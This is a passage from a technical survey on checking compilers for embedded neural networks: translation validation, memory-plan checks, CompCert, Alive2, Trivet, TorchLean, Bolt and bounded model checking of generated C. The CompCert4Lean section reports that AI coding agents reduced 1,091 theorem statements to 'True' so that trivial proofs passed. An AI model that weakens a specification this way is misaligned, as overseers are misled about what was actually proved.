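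For the vector (a, b, c, d), the left side keeps (a, b) and the right side keeps (a, c). After the zeroing, both are (a, 0). For a 4×4 matrix with entries m00 to m33, however, only the bottom-right element of each result becomes zero:

| | Left side | Right side |
|---|---|---|
| First row | m00, m01 | m00, m02 |
| Second row | m10, 0 | m20, 0 |

TensorRight proves rules for any number of axes by checking a few cases. Suppose a rule merges two padding steps, replacing l1 and then l2 zeros at the start of each axis with l1 + l2 zeros. Whether an element is padding depends on conditions such as "every index is at least l2". When such a condition is false, one axis is enough to make it false. If the two sides differed on a tensor with five axes, they would therefore still differ after deleting all but one axis per condition. This rule has two conditions, so a proof for one and two axes covers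 every larger number. If a rule reads the same tensor at several positions, each pair of positions adds one to the largest number of axes that must be checked. The length of each axis remains a variable in the solver's formula.

Arora and colleagues took 175 rules from XLA, the compiler used by the machine-learning framework JAX. They could express 121 of them in TensorRight's language and proved 115, nearly all in less than a second. Of the earlier automatic tools, TASO could express 14 and verify 6, and PET could express 18 and verify 16. Both tools depend on checks at fixed sizes.

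One rule moves padding that comes before a convolution into the convolution itself. te-comp's import step once got this combination of operations wrong. XLA's developers had limited the rule to simple cases and wrote of the others in a code comment that "we cowardly refuse to think about it". TensorRight proved a general version. For example, if the convolution spreads its input pixels two positions apart, three pixels of padding before it become six positions of padding inside it.

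TensorRight's proofs have several limits for embedded use. They treat non-integer values as real numbers, so they don't cover rounding. TensorRight cannot express operations that depend on memory layout, such as reshaping. For 13 of the 17 rules that contain sums or similar reductions, the user had to specify how the terms on the two sides match. The proofs also apply to rules that someone has restated in TensorRight's language, not to the C++ versions that the compiler runs.

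A proof assistant can close that last gap, because it can hold both the rewriting program and the proof about it. *Verifying Peephole Rewriting In SSA Compiler IRs* (Bhat, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) presents such a rewriter for small MLIR-style languages, built in the proof assistant Lean. It proves that the rewriter preserves a program's meaning when it replaces any fragment with an equivalent one. *Verified Tensor-Program Optimization Via High-level Scheduling Rewrites* (Liu, Bernstein and colleagues, 2022) proves a set of tensor optimisations correct in another proof assistant, Coq. An engineer has to use these systems in place of an existing compiler, whereas a validator works alongside it.

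### Loop schedules in Halide

Halide is a widely used language for image and array processing. A Halide program consists of an *algorithm* that defines what to compute and a *schedule* that sets the order of the computations and where to store their results. Halide is meant to guarantee that the schedule never affects the result. The machine-learning compiler TVM grew out of Halide and uses a similar division.

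*Formal Semantics for the Halide Language* (Reinking, Bernstein and Ragan-Kelley, 2022) proves that this promise holds for the core of the language. Older theory covers only transformations that reorder existing computations, but Halide also repeats some computations. For example, a program might compute f(x) = g(x) + g(x + 1) for x from 0 to 5 in two blocks of three. The first block needs g(0) to g(3) and the second needs g(3) to g(6), so the program computes g(3) twice. te-comp's patch inference similarly divides an image into overlapping pieces.

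Halide may also compute more outputs than the user asked for. If the processor handles four values at once, the program rounds six outputs up to eight. The two extra values are meaningless because they depend on parts of g that the program has not computed. The theorem therefore requires the schedule to preserve only the outputs that the user asked for. It also lets a program stop with an error if the compiler cannot find suitable array sizes. The proof covers the language's rules and not the compiler's code, although the work uncovered several bugs in the compiler.

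For the code itself, Clément and Cohen (2022), in *End-to-End Translation Validation for the Halide Language*, validate each compilation. Loops are the main difficulty, since a validator has to work out what each variable contains after any number of iterations. Clément and Cohen modified the compiler to write the expected value next to every assignment. The first layer of the two-input example, before ReLU, would look like this, with the annotations in braces:

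```
for j = 0 to 1:
    r := 0                       {0}
    for k = 0 to 1:
        r := r + w[j,k] * x[k]   {R(j,k)}
    s[j] := r                    {S(j)}
```

R(j, k) is the sum of the products up to index k, and S(j) is the complete sum. At step k, the validator assumes that r holds R(j, k − 1), or 0 at the start, because that is the annotation on the previous assignment. It must then show that adding the next product gives R(j, k). The annotations provide the induction that the validator would otherwise have to find, and a wrong annotation makes the proof fail.

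The validator makes three checks:

- The program writes every output that the algorithm requires.
- It never reads a value before writing it.
- Each assignment writes the value in its annotation.

If the compiler had moved the line r := 0 out of the loop over j, the last check would fail at j = 1 and k = 0, because r would still hold the sum for the first unit. For the input (1, 1), the second unit would get 0.27 + 0.33 = 0.60 instead of 0.33.

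The validator proved 14 of 17 benchmarks correct, each within five minutes. Some of the proofs cover only certain sizes, such as 1,024×1,024 matrices in one benchmark and matrices larger than 512 in two others. The 14 included a convolution layer and a depthwise separable convolution with a fixed grouping factor of 3. Both operations are common in small image classifiers. The validator correctly rejected two of the other three benchmarks, which had a mistake in the algorithm itself, and reached the 15-minute limit on the last. ISA, an older tool that works without annotations, proved seven.

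*HaliVer* (2024) requires more work from the user, who writes annotations that specify what the algorithm should compute. The tool carries these over to the generated C code and verifies both the algorithm and the code against them, so it can also detect mistakes in the algorithm.

### Comparing two GPU kernels

*Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) presents Volta, the first equivalence checker for GPU programs. Volta needs neither annotations nor knowledge of the compiler. It reads assembly-level code for NVIDIA GPUs and does not target embedded devices.

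Volta runs both programs with symbols instead of numbers, which gives a formula for each output, and then decides whether the formulas are equal. One of its examples is softmax. For two inputs, the textbook version computes

e^x0 / (e^x0 + e^x1).

An optimised version first subtracts the larger input M from both:

e^(x0−M) / (e^(x0−M) + e^(x1−M)).

Multiplying the top and bottom by e^M gives the textbook formula. Driscoll and colleagues proved that a program can always decide whether two sums of polynomials multiplied by such exponentials are equal.

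A graphics processor runs thousands of threads in an unpredictable order, but Volta tries only one order. The team proved that if this order reveals no conflict between threads and no deadlock, every other order gives the same formulas. Each benchmark comparison, including those of convolutions and matrix multiplications, took less than three minutes.

The symbolic execution method of Driscoll and colleagues requires fixed array sizes, and control flow and memory addresses must not depend on the data. Much of the C code that te-comp generates has this form, since its loop bounds and buffer addresses are constants. The method could therefore suit microcontroller code too, though they tested it only on NVIDIA kernels.

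### How validation fails

An abstract encoding can cause false alarms. If a compiler replaces 2·x with x + x, a validator that treats multiplication and addition as unrelated functions can find a counterexample that is impossible in actual arithmetic. For a similar reason, mlir-tv cannot validate constant folding in general without exact floating-point arithmetic. Clément and Cohen's validator would have rejected constants folded by Halide, which computes them in floating point and so stores values that differ slightly from the exact real ones. They therefore had to switch off the compiler's floating-point optimisations for three image-processing benchmarks. If a counterexample consists of concrete input values, the engineer can check it by running both programs on them.

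Solvers also run out of time. The Halide benchmark that reached the time limit had array indices with many nested minimums and maximums, which split the problem into too many cases. Dividing a program into small functions helps, as it did for the three MLIR models, but the engineer then has to check that the functions fit together as they did in the original program.

Unsupported operators often limit validation more than speed does. Of 2,467 pairs of functions from MLIR's tests, mlir-tv validated 433, failed on 8 and ran out of time on 8. Most of the others presumably contain operations or types that it does not support. A project should therefore report what share of its compiler steps the validator covered, and treat every unsupported step as unchecked.

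A validator's most dangerous failure is accepting a change that matters. Many validators prove that two programs are equal over the real numbers, or under rules that allow sums to be regrouped. Volta, for example, accepts the textbook and optimised versions of softmax as equivalent. But if both inputs are 100, e^100 is too large for a 32-bit float, so the textbook version divides infinity by infinity and returns "not a number", while the optimised version returns 0.5. Even when nothing overflows, regrouping changes the rounding, so after a successful validation over the reals, the engineer still has to bound the rounding error for the new order of operations.

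An engineer who needs bit-exact floating point can select exact arithmetic in mlir-tv or in Clément and Cohen's validator, but has to switch off the compiler's regrouping, and the checks then take longer. Integer networks are better suited to validation, because regrouping doesn't change their results unless a sum saturates. Uninterpreted functions also test requantisation strictly. If the compiler replaces one rounding rule with another, the two versions contain different functions, and the validator raises an alarm.

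Array indices can also overflow, although Clément and Cohen assume they never do. C's `int` type usually has 16 bits on 8-bit microcontrollers, so an index above 32,767 would break that assumption.

### Checking a memory plan

A memory plan assigns an address to every tensor. It involves no arithmetic on the data, so a validator can check it exactly, without abstraction or a solver.

te-comp places all tensors in one block of memory, the arena. According to Ngo, its planner works as follows:

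1. It determines each tensor's lifetime, from the step that writes it to the last step that reads it.
2. It lets certain results share the address of their input. These are reshaped tensors and the outputs of in-place depthwise convolutions.
3. It reduces the size of tensors that the program processes in patches.
4. It sorts the tensors by size and gives each one, starting with the largest, the lowest address that does not conflict with those already in place.
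5. It records the addresses and the total size for the code generator.

Ngo describes no separate check of the result. A validator needs one main rule. Let tensor i have size n_i and start at address o_i. If two tensors i and j are alive in the same step, then either

o_i + n_i ≤ o_j or o_j + n_j ≤ o_i,

unless someone has proved that sharing the address is safe. Every tensor must also fit into the arena.

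Suppose a small network runs in three steps, after the caller has written the input A in step 0:

- Step 1: a convolution reads A and writes B.
- Step 2: a depthwise convolution reads B and writes C in place.
- Step 3: a convolution with a 3×3 filter reads C and A together and writes the output D.

The caller reads D in step 4. The planner produces this plan, which contains one error:

| Tensor | Size | Alive in steps | Addresses |
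|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 KB | 0–3 | 24–32 KB |
| B | 24 KB | 1–2 | 0–24 KB |
| C | 24 KB | 2–3 | 0–24 KB |
| D | 8 KB | 3–4 | 24–32 KB |

The validator compares all six pairs:

| Pair | Both alive in | Addresses | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Steps 1–2 | Disjoint | Pass |
| A and C | Steps 2–3 | Disjoint | Pass |
| A and D | Step 3 | Identical | Fail |
| B and C | Step 2 | Identical | Needs an in-place proof |
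| B and D | Never | Disjoint | Pass |
| C and D | Step 3 | Disjoint | Pass |

In step 3, the program writes the first pixel of D over the first pixel of A. When the 3×3 filter reads that pixel of A again for the neighbouring output, it gets a value of D instead. The planner did not count step 3's read of A, so it ended A's lifetime at step 1 and treated the address as free. The correct address for D is 32 KB, which increases the arena from 32 to 40 KB, so a comparison of memory use alone would favour the faulty plan.

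The validator must work out the lifetimes itself from the operations in the program. If it took them from the planner, A's lifetime would end at step 1, A and D would never be alive together, and the faulty plan would pass. The validator should also take the sizes from the generated loops rather than the planner, because te-comp's planner reduces some of them.

#### Proving that an in-place update is safe

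B and C deliberately share addresses, which saves 24 KB. Overwriting the input directly would be wrong, even for a depthwise convolution. For example, a filter that adds each pixel to its two neighbours, with zeros beyond the ends, should turn a row of pixels 1, 2, 3 into 3, 6, 5. If the program writes the first output over the first pixel, the row becomes 3, 2, 3, and the second output is 8 instead of 6.

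The update is safe if the program copies a channel into a separate buffer before computing that channel's outputs from the copy. Writing channel 1 of C overwrites only channel 1 of B, and no other output channel depends on it. te-comp reserves a buffer for one padded channel, presumably for this purpose. The proof has to establish that the copy comes before the first write and that the buffer overlaps no live tensor.

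Some overlaps are safe without a copy. If step 3 only added A to a tensor of the same shape, element by element, it would read each element of A just before overwriting it, and the plan that failed above would be correct. Whether an overlap is safe therefore depends on the order of reads and writes within a step as well as on the tensors' lifetimes.

#### Why the check is sufficient

The proof uses a simulation relation that holds when every live tensor has its correct values at its assigned address. It holds once the caller has written A. Each later step reads correct inputs and writes only to its own output and to scratch buffers. The pairwise check guarantees that the output overlaps no other live tensor, except in in-place updates, which have their own proofs. The relation therefore holds after every step, so D is correct at the end. The argument assumes that each operation stays within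 its arrays and computes the right values.

The check is fast, since even the largest of Ngo's test models has only 353 tensors, which gives 62,128 pairs. An engineer can also have the generated program record every arena address it reads or writes. If none of these addresses depends on the data, the record is the same for every input, so checking one run is enough. Comparing outputs with a reference program gives weaker evidence, because te-comp's outputs already differ slightly from TensorFlow Lite's, and an overlap that damages only a few border pixels could go unnoticed among those differences.

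Two details of te-comp complicate the check. Some depthwise convolutions shrink the tensor, and the planner then reuses the end of the old buffer. The validator has to treat that part as a separate region with a shorter lifetime. te-comp also gives the application direct access to the input and output inside the arena. A valid plan may put the next input where the last output was, because the two are never live at the same time during a run. An application that writes a new sensor reading before reading the previous result would then overwrite that result. The validator assumes that the application reads each result first, so this has to become a requirement on the application code.

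## Checking machine code and accelerator instructions

After the engineer validates the loops and the memory plan, a compiler still has to translate the C or LLVM code into machine code. If the device has a neural-network accelerator, part of the network becomes a series of commands to that accelerator instead. A mistake in either translation can break a property that every earlier step preserved.

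### What CompCert guarantees

Leroy (2009), in *A formally verified compiler back-end*, defines what CompCert preserves. A program's *behaviour* records whether the program terminates, runs forever or "goes wrong" by executing an undefined operation, along with its inputs and outputs on the way. A program is *safe* if none of its possible behaviours goes wrong. For a source program S and compiled code C, the theorem is:

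If CompCert compiles a safe source program without reporting an error, then every behaviour of the compiled code is a possible behaviour of the source program.

The theorem does not require the compiled code C to have all the behaviours of the source program S, because the C language leaves some choices to the compiler, such as the order of evaluation within an expression. The safety condition gives the compiler more freedom. If S divides by zero but never uses the result, the compiler may delete the division, and C then runs normally where S would have gone wrong.

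It follows that if the source program S is safe and all its behaviours meet a specification, so do all behaviours of the compiled code C. A program for the two-input example might read x1 and x2 from a sensor and send y to an actuator. If someone has proved that the program's C source is safe and never sends a y above 0.546, the same holds for the assembly code. The property must concern values the program outputs, because a behaviour does not include the contents of internal arrays, running time or stack use.

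Leroy proved the theorem in the opposite direction, that C can do whatever a safe S can do, because such a proof can follow the execution of S step by step. This is enough because the assembly language is deterministic, so C has only one behaviour for given inputs and cannot have any that S lacks.

*Formally verified 32- and 64-bit integer division using double-precision floating-point arithmetic* (2022) explains that on most architectures the CompCert compiler translates a 32-bit floating-point addition in C into a 32-bit floating-point addition in assembly. Both additions are defined by the same function, which computes the output bits from the input bits and comes from Flocq, a library for the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq). The machine code therefore rounds exactly where the C program does. CompCert's correctness theorem does not bound the difference between the C program's results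 and those of real arithmetic, so the engineer still needs a bound on the rounding error.

This approach rules out optimisations that change rounding, such as introducing fused multiply-adds. *Towards Verified Compilation of Floating-point Optimization in Scientific Computing Programs* (2025) takes a first step towards allowing them. It defines the fused instruction in Rocq and bases proofs about these optimisations on Flocq.

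CompCert is used in industry. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes a nuclear plant control system whose developers use CompCert to compile generated C code to ARMv7 machine code. They strictly avoid CompCert extensions that have no correctness proof. A team compiling a neural network would face a similar restriction. For example, te-comp's microcontroller code depends on a multiply instruction for which standard C has no operator, so the team would have to use te-comp's generic C code or justify the instruction separately.

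### How avionics teams connect the proofs

Urban and Miné describe how aviation companies combine CompCert with tools that prove the C program safe. Several of these tools supply something that another assumes:

1. Frama-C proves that individual C functions meet their contracts. It assumes that pointers are valid and that arithmetic does not overflow. An SMT solver settles 95% of the resulting conditions automatically, and engineers help with the rest.
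2. Astrée analyses the whole program for run-time errors such as overflow and invalid array accesses. If it finds none, Frama-C's assumptions hold, and so does CompCert's safety condition.
3. Fluctuat bounds the rounding errors of numerical C libraries.
4. CompCert compiles the program, so what the first two tools established about the C code also holds for the compiled code.
5. aiT and StackAnalyzer examine the binary and compute upper limits on running time and stack use, which CompCert's theorem leaves out.

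The compiler's users do not need to know its proof. The first step is the difficult one for a neural network, because the contract of the top-level function would have to be the network's property.

### Verified compilers and verified validators

Proving a compiler correct is expensive, so Leroy compares it with proving a validator correct. Write S ≈ C for "C preserves the meaning of S". The two proofs establish:

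- verified compiler: for all S and C, if Compile(S) = C, then S ≈ C
- verified validator: for all S and C, if Validate(S, C) = true, then S ≈ C

Most validators described so far have no such proof. Leroy shows that any compiler becomes a verified one if it runs a verified validator on each result and reports an error whenever the validator returns "false". If an optimisation stays within one language, the compiler can keep the unoptimised program instead of reporting an error.

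The second approach is useful when a result is hard to find but easy to check. CompCert uses it for register allocation, the choice of which variables to keep in the processor's registers. An unverified algorithm computes an allocation, and a verified validator checks it.

Under either definition, a compiler that rejects every program counts as verified, so developers have to test whether a given compiler accepts their network code.

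Validators also exist for ordinary compilers. *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* (2026) describes two that reach assembly code. Rival's validator compares C programs with the PowerPC code that GCC generates at a common optimisation level, without loop unrolling. It matches variables using the compiler's debugging information, some of which was wrong and had to be corrected by hand. Dynamo compares unoptimised LLVM code with optimised x86 assembly, one procedure at a time, and needs no hints from the compiler. Neither would directly help a team that compiles for an ARM microcontroller.

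### Checking LLVM's optimisations

LLVM is a compiler framework whose optimisations work on an intermediate representation shared by many languages and processors. Its developers routinely check proposed optimisations with Alive2. Like mlir-tv, Alive2 uses an SMT solver to compare a function before and after optimisation.

Undefined operations complicate the comparison. LLVM gives some of them, such as an overflow in an addition that the program had promised would not overflow, a special result named *poison*. The new function is correct if it meets these conditions for every input:

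- If the old function returns an ordinary value, the new one returns the same value.
- If the old function returns poison, the new one may return anything but must not trigger undefined behaviour at once, as a division by zero would.
- If the old function triggers undefined behaviour at once, the new one may do anything.

*LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists three limits of Alive2. The solver can run out of time on wide integers or long functions. Each check covers only one integer width, so a proof for 32 bits does not apply to 64. Alive2 also unrolls loops only up to a fixed number of iterations. The last limit matters most for neural networks. If Alive2 unrolls the first 8 iterations of a loop over 784 pixels, it can miss a mistake that affects only the last few pixels.

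#### Trivet

Liao and colleagues built Trivet, in which a language model writes proofs and the proof assistant Lean checks them. It works as follows:

1. A conventional program finds every operation that could cause undefined behaviour and splits the proof into cases.
2. The program proves the routine cases and leaves gaps for the others. The gaps usually concern whether both functions return the same value and whether the new one adds undefined behaviour.
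3. The language model, GPT-5.5, fills the gaps and revises its attempt when Lean reports an error.
4. Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks every proof, accepts or rejects the result. Trivet also rejects a proof if the model has changed the theorem, left a gap or added an axiom.

At the same time, the model searches for numbers that would refute the optimisation. Trivet turns each proposed counterexample into a formal proof that the optimisation is wrong, and Lean checks this proof too. A hallucinated proof or counterexample therefore wastes time but cannot produce a wrong verdict if Lean and the formal definition of LLVM code are correct.

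Loops need an *invariant*, a statement that is true before every iteration. In one example, a loop computes ⌊n/a⌋ and counts how often it can subtract b from the result. The optimiser replaces the loop by the single division n/(a·b). With x as the remaining value and q as the count, the model supplied the invariant

q + ⌊x/b⌋ = ⌊n/(a·b)⌋.

For n = 100, a = 3 and b = 4, x starts at 33 and the right-hand side is 8. After three subtractions, x is 21 and q is 3, and 3 + ⌊21/4⌋ is still 8. When x drops below 4, ⌊x/4⌋ is zero, so q is 8. This proof covers any number of iterations.

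The study used 148 optimisations based on real LLVM code and allowed two hours for each.

| Optimisations | Cases | Decided by Alive2 | Decided by Trivet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, one width, easy for Alive2 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Valid, one width, hard for Alive2 | 15 | 5 | 15 |
| Valid, all permitted widths | 30 | Not supported | 30 |
| Invalid, one width | 30 | 29 | 30 |
| Invalid, all permitted widths | 30 | Not supported | 30 |
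| Valid, with a loop | 14 | Only up to a bound | 14 |
| Invalid, with a loop | 14 | Only up to a bound | 13 |

Liao and colleagues chose half of the one-width cases because Alive2 could not settle them within 10 seconds, so Alive2 fails more often in the table than it would in everyday use. On the easy valid cases, Alive2 took less than a second and Trivet about eight minutes on average. Trivet is therefore more useful as a fallback when Alive2 fails than as a replacement for it.

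Trivet covers only integer instructions, without memory accesses or floating point, and only simple loops that the optimiser removes completely. It could check a simplification of the integer arithmetic in requantisation, but not the loop that reads a layer's weights from memory.

### CompCert4Lean and the cost of proofs

The first version of CompCert had 42,000 lines of Rocq and took about three person-years of work over five years. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompCert4Lean*, report that AI coding agents directed by one expert ported the current version, whose Rocq modules have 149,038 lines, to Lean in about six weeks. The agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and later GPT-6 Astra, completed all 4,908 recorded proof obligations and used at least 83.5 billion tokens, most of them repeated input.

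The expert sent 1,071 messages, of which 951 organised the work, 117 reviewed or discussed technical content, and only three gave technical direction. But the agents were translating an existing development, so they already had its definitions, lemmas and proof strategies. For a new verified compiler, somebody would also have to design these.

The agents first translated the definitions and statements and postponed most proofs. The first audit then found 1,091 statements that an agent had reduced to "True", which Lean accepts with a trivial proof. Reviewing and repairing the translation used about 59% of the tokens, more than proving the theorems did. A proof checker cannot detect such errors, because it only checks that a proof matches its statement. The same errors could occur when proving a property of a neural network, so a team that lets agents write the proof still has to read the theorem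 statement.

Wang and colleagues tested the port by comparing its intermediate code with the original compiler's on more than 18,800 programs. The code was identical after each of nine stages. The port generates only x86-64 code, so microcontroller projects cannot use it yet.

The port may still make a verified compiler easier to extend. In 24 hours of active work, GPT-6 Astra added path splitting, loop unrolling and instruction scheduling to it, each with a correctness proof. On 29 test programs, the resulting code took 11.7% less time to run than code from the original CompCert, though compilation took twice as long. The same model improved the Rocq version by only 2.3%. It made one attempt on each version, so the difference could be partly luck.

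Faster code would remove a common objection to CompCert. On the same 29 programs, code from the original CompCert took about 26% longer to run than code from GCC. For larger programs, the slowdown ranged from 1% for a database to more than 100% for a particle simulation. These measurements come from a desktop processor, and the slowdown for integer network code on a microcontroller may differ.

### What TorchLean proves

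CompCert's proof begins with C code. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TORCHLEAN*, start from the other end and define neural networks inside Lean. A TorchLean network is a graph of operators, and the same graph can compute with real numbers, intervals or an exact model of 32-bit floating point. The main results are:

- Interval bounds are sound. If each operator's output interval contains all values it can produce from its input intervals, then the same holds for the whole graph, by induction over the order of the operators.
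- Backpropagation computes the correct derivative over the real numbers if each operator in the graph meets a local condition. Proofs about controllers often need derivatives.
- Each basic operation in the floating-point model returns the exact real result, correctly rounded, as long as no infinity or invalid value occurs.

TorchLean can also check certificates from an external verifier such as α,β-CROWN. The verifier supplies bounds for every layer, and Lean recomputes the steps that lead to the property, so the engineer does not have to trust the verifier. For a linear classifier of 8×8-pixel digits, the checker confirmed robustness for 318 of 360 test images in an average of 0.03 milliseconds each. On 30 harder problems in the style of the verification competition, TorchLean's own bounds proved at most 6, while an external verifier's bounds were tight enough to prove 13.

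However, the competition-style tests used Lean's fast floating-point numbers, which Lean's kernel cannot reason about, so their results assume that the hardware's arithmetic is correct. The exact model avoids this assumption, but one step in training a controller took about 1,200 seconds with it, compared with 0.015 seconds in PyTorch.

TorchLean's guarantees extend only as far as the computation graph. George and colleagues state that the proofs do not cover graphics-processor kernels, hardware floating point or the tools that export networks. The number formats they list do not include quantised integers.

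CompCert4Lean and TorchLean both use Lean, so their theorems could in principle be combined, but neither provides a verified translation from graph to C. Parts of such a translation exist in Rocq. *Verification of Compiler-to-Accelerator Mappings for Machine Learning Accelerators* mentions two verified compilers that produce C or similar code, one from a tensor language and the other from loop programs.

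### Bolt: checking commands to an accelerator

The main processor controls an accelerator by writing numbers to special memory addresses. The accelerator treats each write as a command instead of running ordinary machine code. A compiler might replace the loops of a whole layer with a few such writes. Some set the layer's size and the location of its data, and the last one starts the computation. One wrong number in these writes can make the accelerator compute a different function.

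Bolt, the tool presented in the same paper, proves that such a replacement is correct. Its hardest case is a linear layer on FlexASR, a speech recognition accelerator. The proof has four steps.

Bolt starts from a formal model of how each command changes the accelerator's visible state. The user writes the model as a program, which exposes the loops hidden in the hardware. The few commands for the linear layer become 28 loops, many of which run in parallel.

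Of the 28 loops, 10 compute and 18 move data. To align the loops, the user rewrites the compiler's version of the layer until it has the same 10 computing loops. Suppose the software has one loop over 8 outputs, indexed by j, and the accelerator has 4 arithmetic units that each compute 2 outputs. The user would split the software loop into a loop over r from 0 to 1 and a loop over p from 0 to 3, with j = 4r + p. For FlexASR, the alignment took 29 rewriting steps.

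To relate the data layouts, the user specifies where each element of the software's array belongs in the accelerator's memory. In the small example, the weights for output 4r + p should be in position r of unit p. If the program instead stored the weights for outputs 0 and 1 in unit 0, those for outputs 2 and 3 in unit 1, and so on, the accelerator would compute output 1 with the weights for output 2. The specified correspondence would then be false, and the proof would fail.

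Bolt merges both versions into one combined program that runs the aligned loops side by side. It uses the data correspondences as loop invariants, and the solver Z3 checks that they hold at the start, that every iteration preserves them and that they imply equal outputs. For the linear layer, the combined program has 29 loops, nested up to seven deep, and Z3 must check 15 conditions.

The user also had to supply 11 descriptions of data layouts and 25 invariants for this case. This takes a lot of expert work, but the compiler can reuse a verified replacement in every network that needs a layer of that size.

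Z3 verified the linear layer only at reduced sizes. With 4 time steps, 16 inputs and 16 outputs it took 7 minutes, and with twice as many of each it took 5 hours. At the hardware's real size, with 16 time steps, 64 inputs and 64 outputs, it timed out at the six-hour limit. A mistake that appears only at full size, such as overlapping buffers, could therefore go undetected. Three pooling operations and one version of a convolution on another accelerator passed at full size, but another version of the convolution passed only at a reduced size.

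Bolt does not check rounding. The FlexASR accelerator uses its own number formats, and Bolt treats operations in these formats as unknown functions. To make the software version comparable with the accelerator version, the user replaces its ordinary multiplication with the accelerator's. The proof then shows that both versions multiply the same numbers in corresponding places, but the engineer still has to bound the effect of the new number format.

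### Checking every stage down to the circuit

Melchert and colleagues validate a compiler for a reconfigurable array, a grid of small arithmetic and memory units whose connections the compiler sets for each program. They compare the program before and after each of five stages: assigning arithmetic to units, assigning data to memories, placing and connecting the units, adding delay registers, and generating the configuration bits. The last check uses the circuit design with the configuration bits filled in.

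After some compiler stages, the outputs appear later because data take time to travel through the array. The compiler fixes the timing of everything in the array in advance, so the validator reads the expected delay d from the compiler and compares the old output in clock cycle c with the new output in cycle c + d.

A 64×64 image takes at least 4,096 cycles to process, and checking all of those cycles in one formula exhausted 252 GB of memory even for the simplest program. The group therefore runs many shorter checks, each starting at a different point in the program's execution. Each check restricts the memory counters to the values the timetable allows at that point, but lets other stored values be arbitrary.

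The method handled all 20 test programs, most of which were small tests of single operations, while the rest were mainly image filters. The slowest check took more than six hours. The method detected every fault that the group had inserted, along with several unknown ones in a compiler and chip design that had been in development for over six years. One of these unknown faults was that the specification of a multiplication treated negative 16-bit numbers as large positive ones. For −1 times −1, the middle 16 bits of the 32-bit product should be 0, as the circuit correctly computed, but the specification gave 65,024.

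Unlike Bolt, this approach needs no invariants from the user, models the arithmetic bit by bit and shows which compiler stage caused a fault. However, it depends on the compiler's schedule, so it suits only accelerators with fixed timing, and each new program needs its own checks. Bolt needs no information from the compiler, so it is the better choice for an existing accelerator with a closed toolchain, if a formal model of the hardware is available.

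### What the engineer still has to trust

*QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, divides the unproved parts that a correctness proof depends on into formal models, components without a model, and proof tools. The table applies this division to the methods above. Its CompCert entries draw on *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) and *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022).

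| Trusted part | Used by | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Formal models** | | |
| Definitions of C and assembly | CompCert | The processor behaves differently from its definition |
| Command-level accelerator model | Bolt | The circuit differs from the model |
| Definition of LLVM code | Alive2, Trivet | A rule about undefined behaviour is wrong |
| **Components without a model** | | |
| Preprocessor and C front end | CompCert | The compiler misreads the source file |
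| Final expansion into instructions | CompCert | Code for the stack or for copying memory is wrong |
| Assembler and linker | CompCert | The binary differs from the assembly code |
| Calling convention | CompCert | A library expects its arguments in another place |
| Halide compiler | Melchert and colleagues | The first checked version is already wrong |
| **Proof tools** | | |
| Proof checker and its axioms | CompCert, Trivet, TorchLean | The checker accepts a false theorem |
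| Tools that make the proved compiler executable | CompCert | The running compiler differs from the proved one |
| SMT solver and translation into logic | Alive2, Bolt, Melchert and colleagues | The solver overlooks a counterexample |
| Rewrite rules | Bolt | An alignment step changes the function |
| Yosys, which converts circuits to logic | Melchert and colleagues | The formula describes another circuit |

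In the tests of CompCert4Lean, 37 of 22,062 test records had outputs that differed from the expected ones. In 35 of these, code compiled by CompCert passed a C structure to a function compiled by GCC, and the two compilers' calling conventions place structures differently. A network that calls a supplier's precompiled kernel library could fail in the same way, even if the network's code and the library are each correct. The engineer can avoid this by compiling both with one compiler or by passing only plain numbers and pointers between them.

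## Checking the generated C code with software verifiers

An engineer can skip most of the stage-by-stage argument by proving the property on the last C file the toolchain produces. That file contains the final weights and order of operations, so the proof needs neither a margin nor an error bound. If the exporter or the graph compiler made a mistake that violates the property, the proof fails. A verified compiler can cover the one remaining step, from C to machine code.

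*Software verifiers* either find an execution of a program that violates a given condition or prove that none exists. They follow the rules of C, including those for rounding, but most have no special handling for neural networks.

### From a property to a formula over bits

The engineer writes a short main program, called a harness, around the generated function. For the two-input example, it could look like this:

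```
float x[2], y;
x[0] = nondet_float();
x[1] = nondet_float();
assume(x[0] >= 0.0f && x[0] <= 1.0f);
assume(x[1] >= 0.0f && x[1] <= 1.0f);
y = network(x);
assert(y <= 0.546f);
```

The function nondet_float stands for every possible 32-bit value. The assumptions discard all executions with inputs outside D_in, and the assertion requires the output to lie in D_out. The assertion also fails if the network returns "not a number", because any comparison with that value is false. The compiler also rounds the constant 0.546, and Sena and colleagues warn that the engineer must check that such rounding doesn't change the intended condition.

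Many verifiers then use *bounded model checking*. Kroening, Schrammel and Tautschnig (2023), in *The C Bounded Model Checker*, describe how their tool CBMC does this:

1. It replaces each loop with copies of its body. The loop over the two inputs becomes two copies.
2. It renames the variables so that the program assigns each one only once. The repeated line r = r + w·x becomes r1 = r0 + 0.62·x0 and r2 = r1 − 0.35·x1.
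3. It combines these equations with the assumptions and the negated assertion.
4. It turns every operation into constraints on single bits, including the rounding of each floating-point addition, and passes the formula to a solver.
5. If the solver finds a solution, CBMC prints the input and the steps that lead to the violation. If there is no solution, the assertion holds for every execution that the copied loops cover.

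ESBMC, a related verifier, began on the same code base. According to *ESBMC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026), the tool passes its formulas to one of several SMT solvers and adds k-induction, which can prove properties of loops that have no fixed limit on their iterations.

Setting a loop limit too low can make a false property pass. Suppose a loop over 784 pixels always runs to the end, but the engineer limits CBMC to 100 copies of the loop body. Kroening and colleagues explain that, by default, CBMC then assumes the loop has finished after those copies. No execution meets that assumption, so every later assertion passes. An option called "unwinding assertions" makes CBMC report that the limit is too low instead. CPAchecker, another verifier, returns "unknown" in this situation, according to *Software Verification with CPAchecker 3.0* (2024).

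Contradictory input ranges have the same effect. In an early version of the benchmark described below, two harnesses for a lunar lander had constants with missing exponents, which left no permitted inputs. An engineer can detect this by temporarily replacing the final assertion with one that is always false. If the verifier still reports success, no execution reaches the assertion.

### A benchmark with known answers

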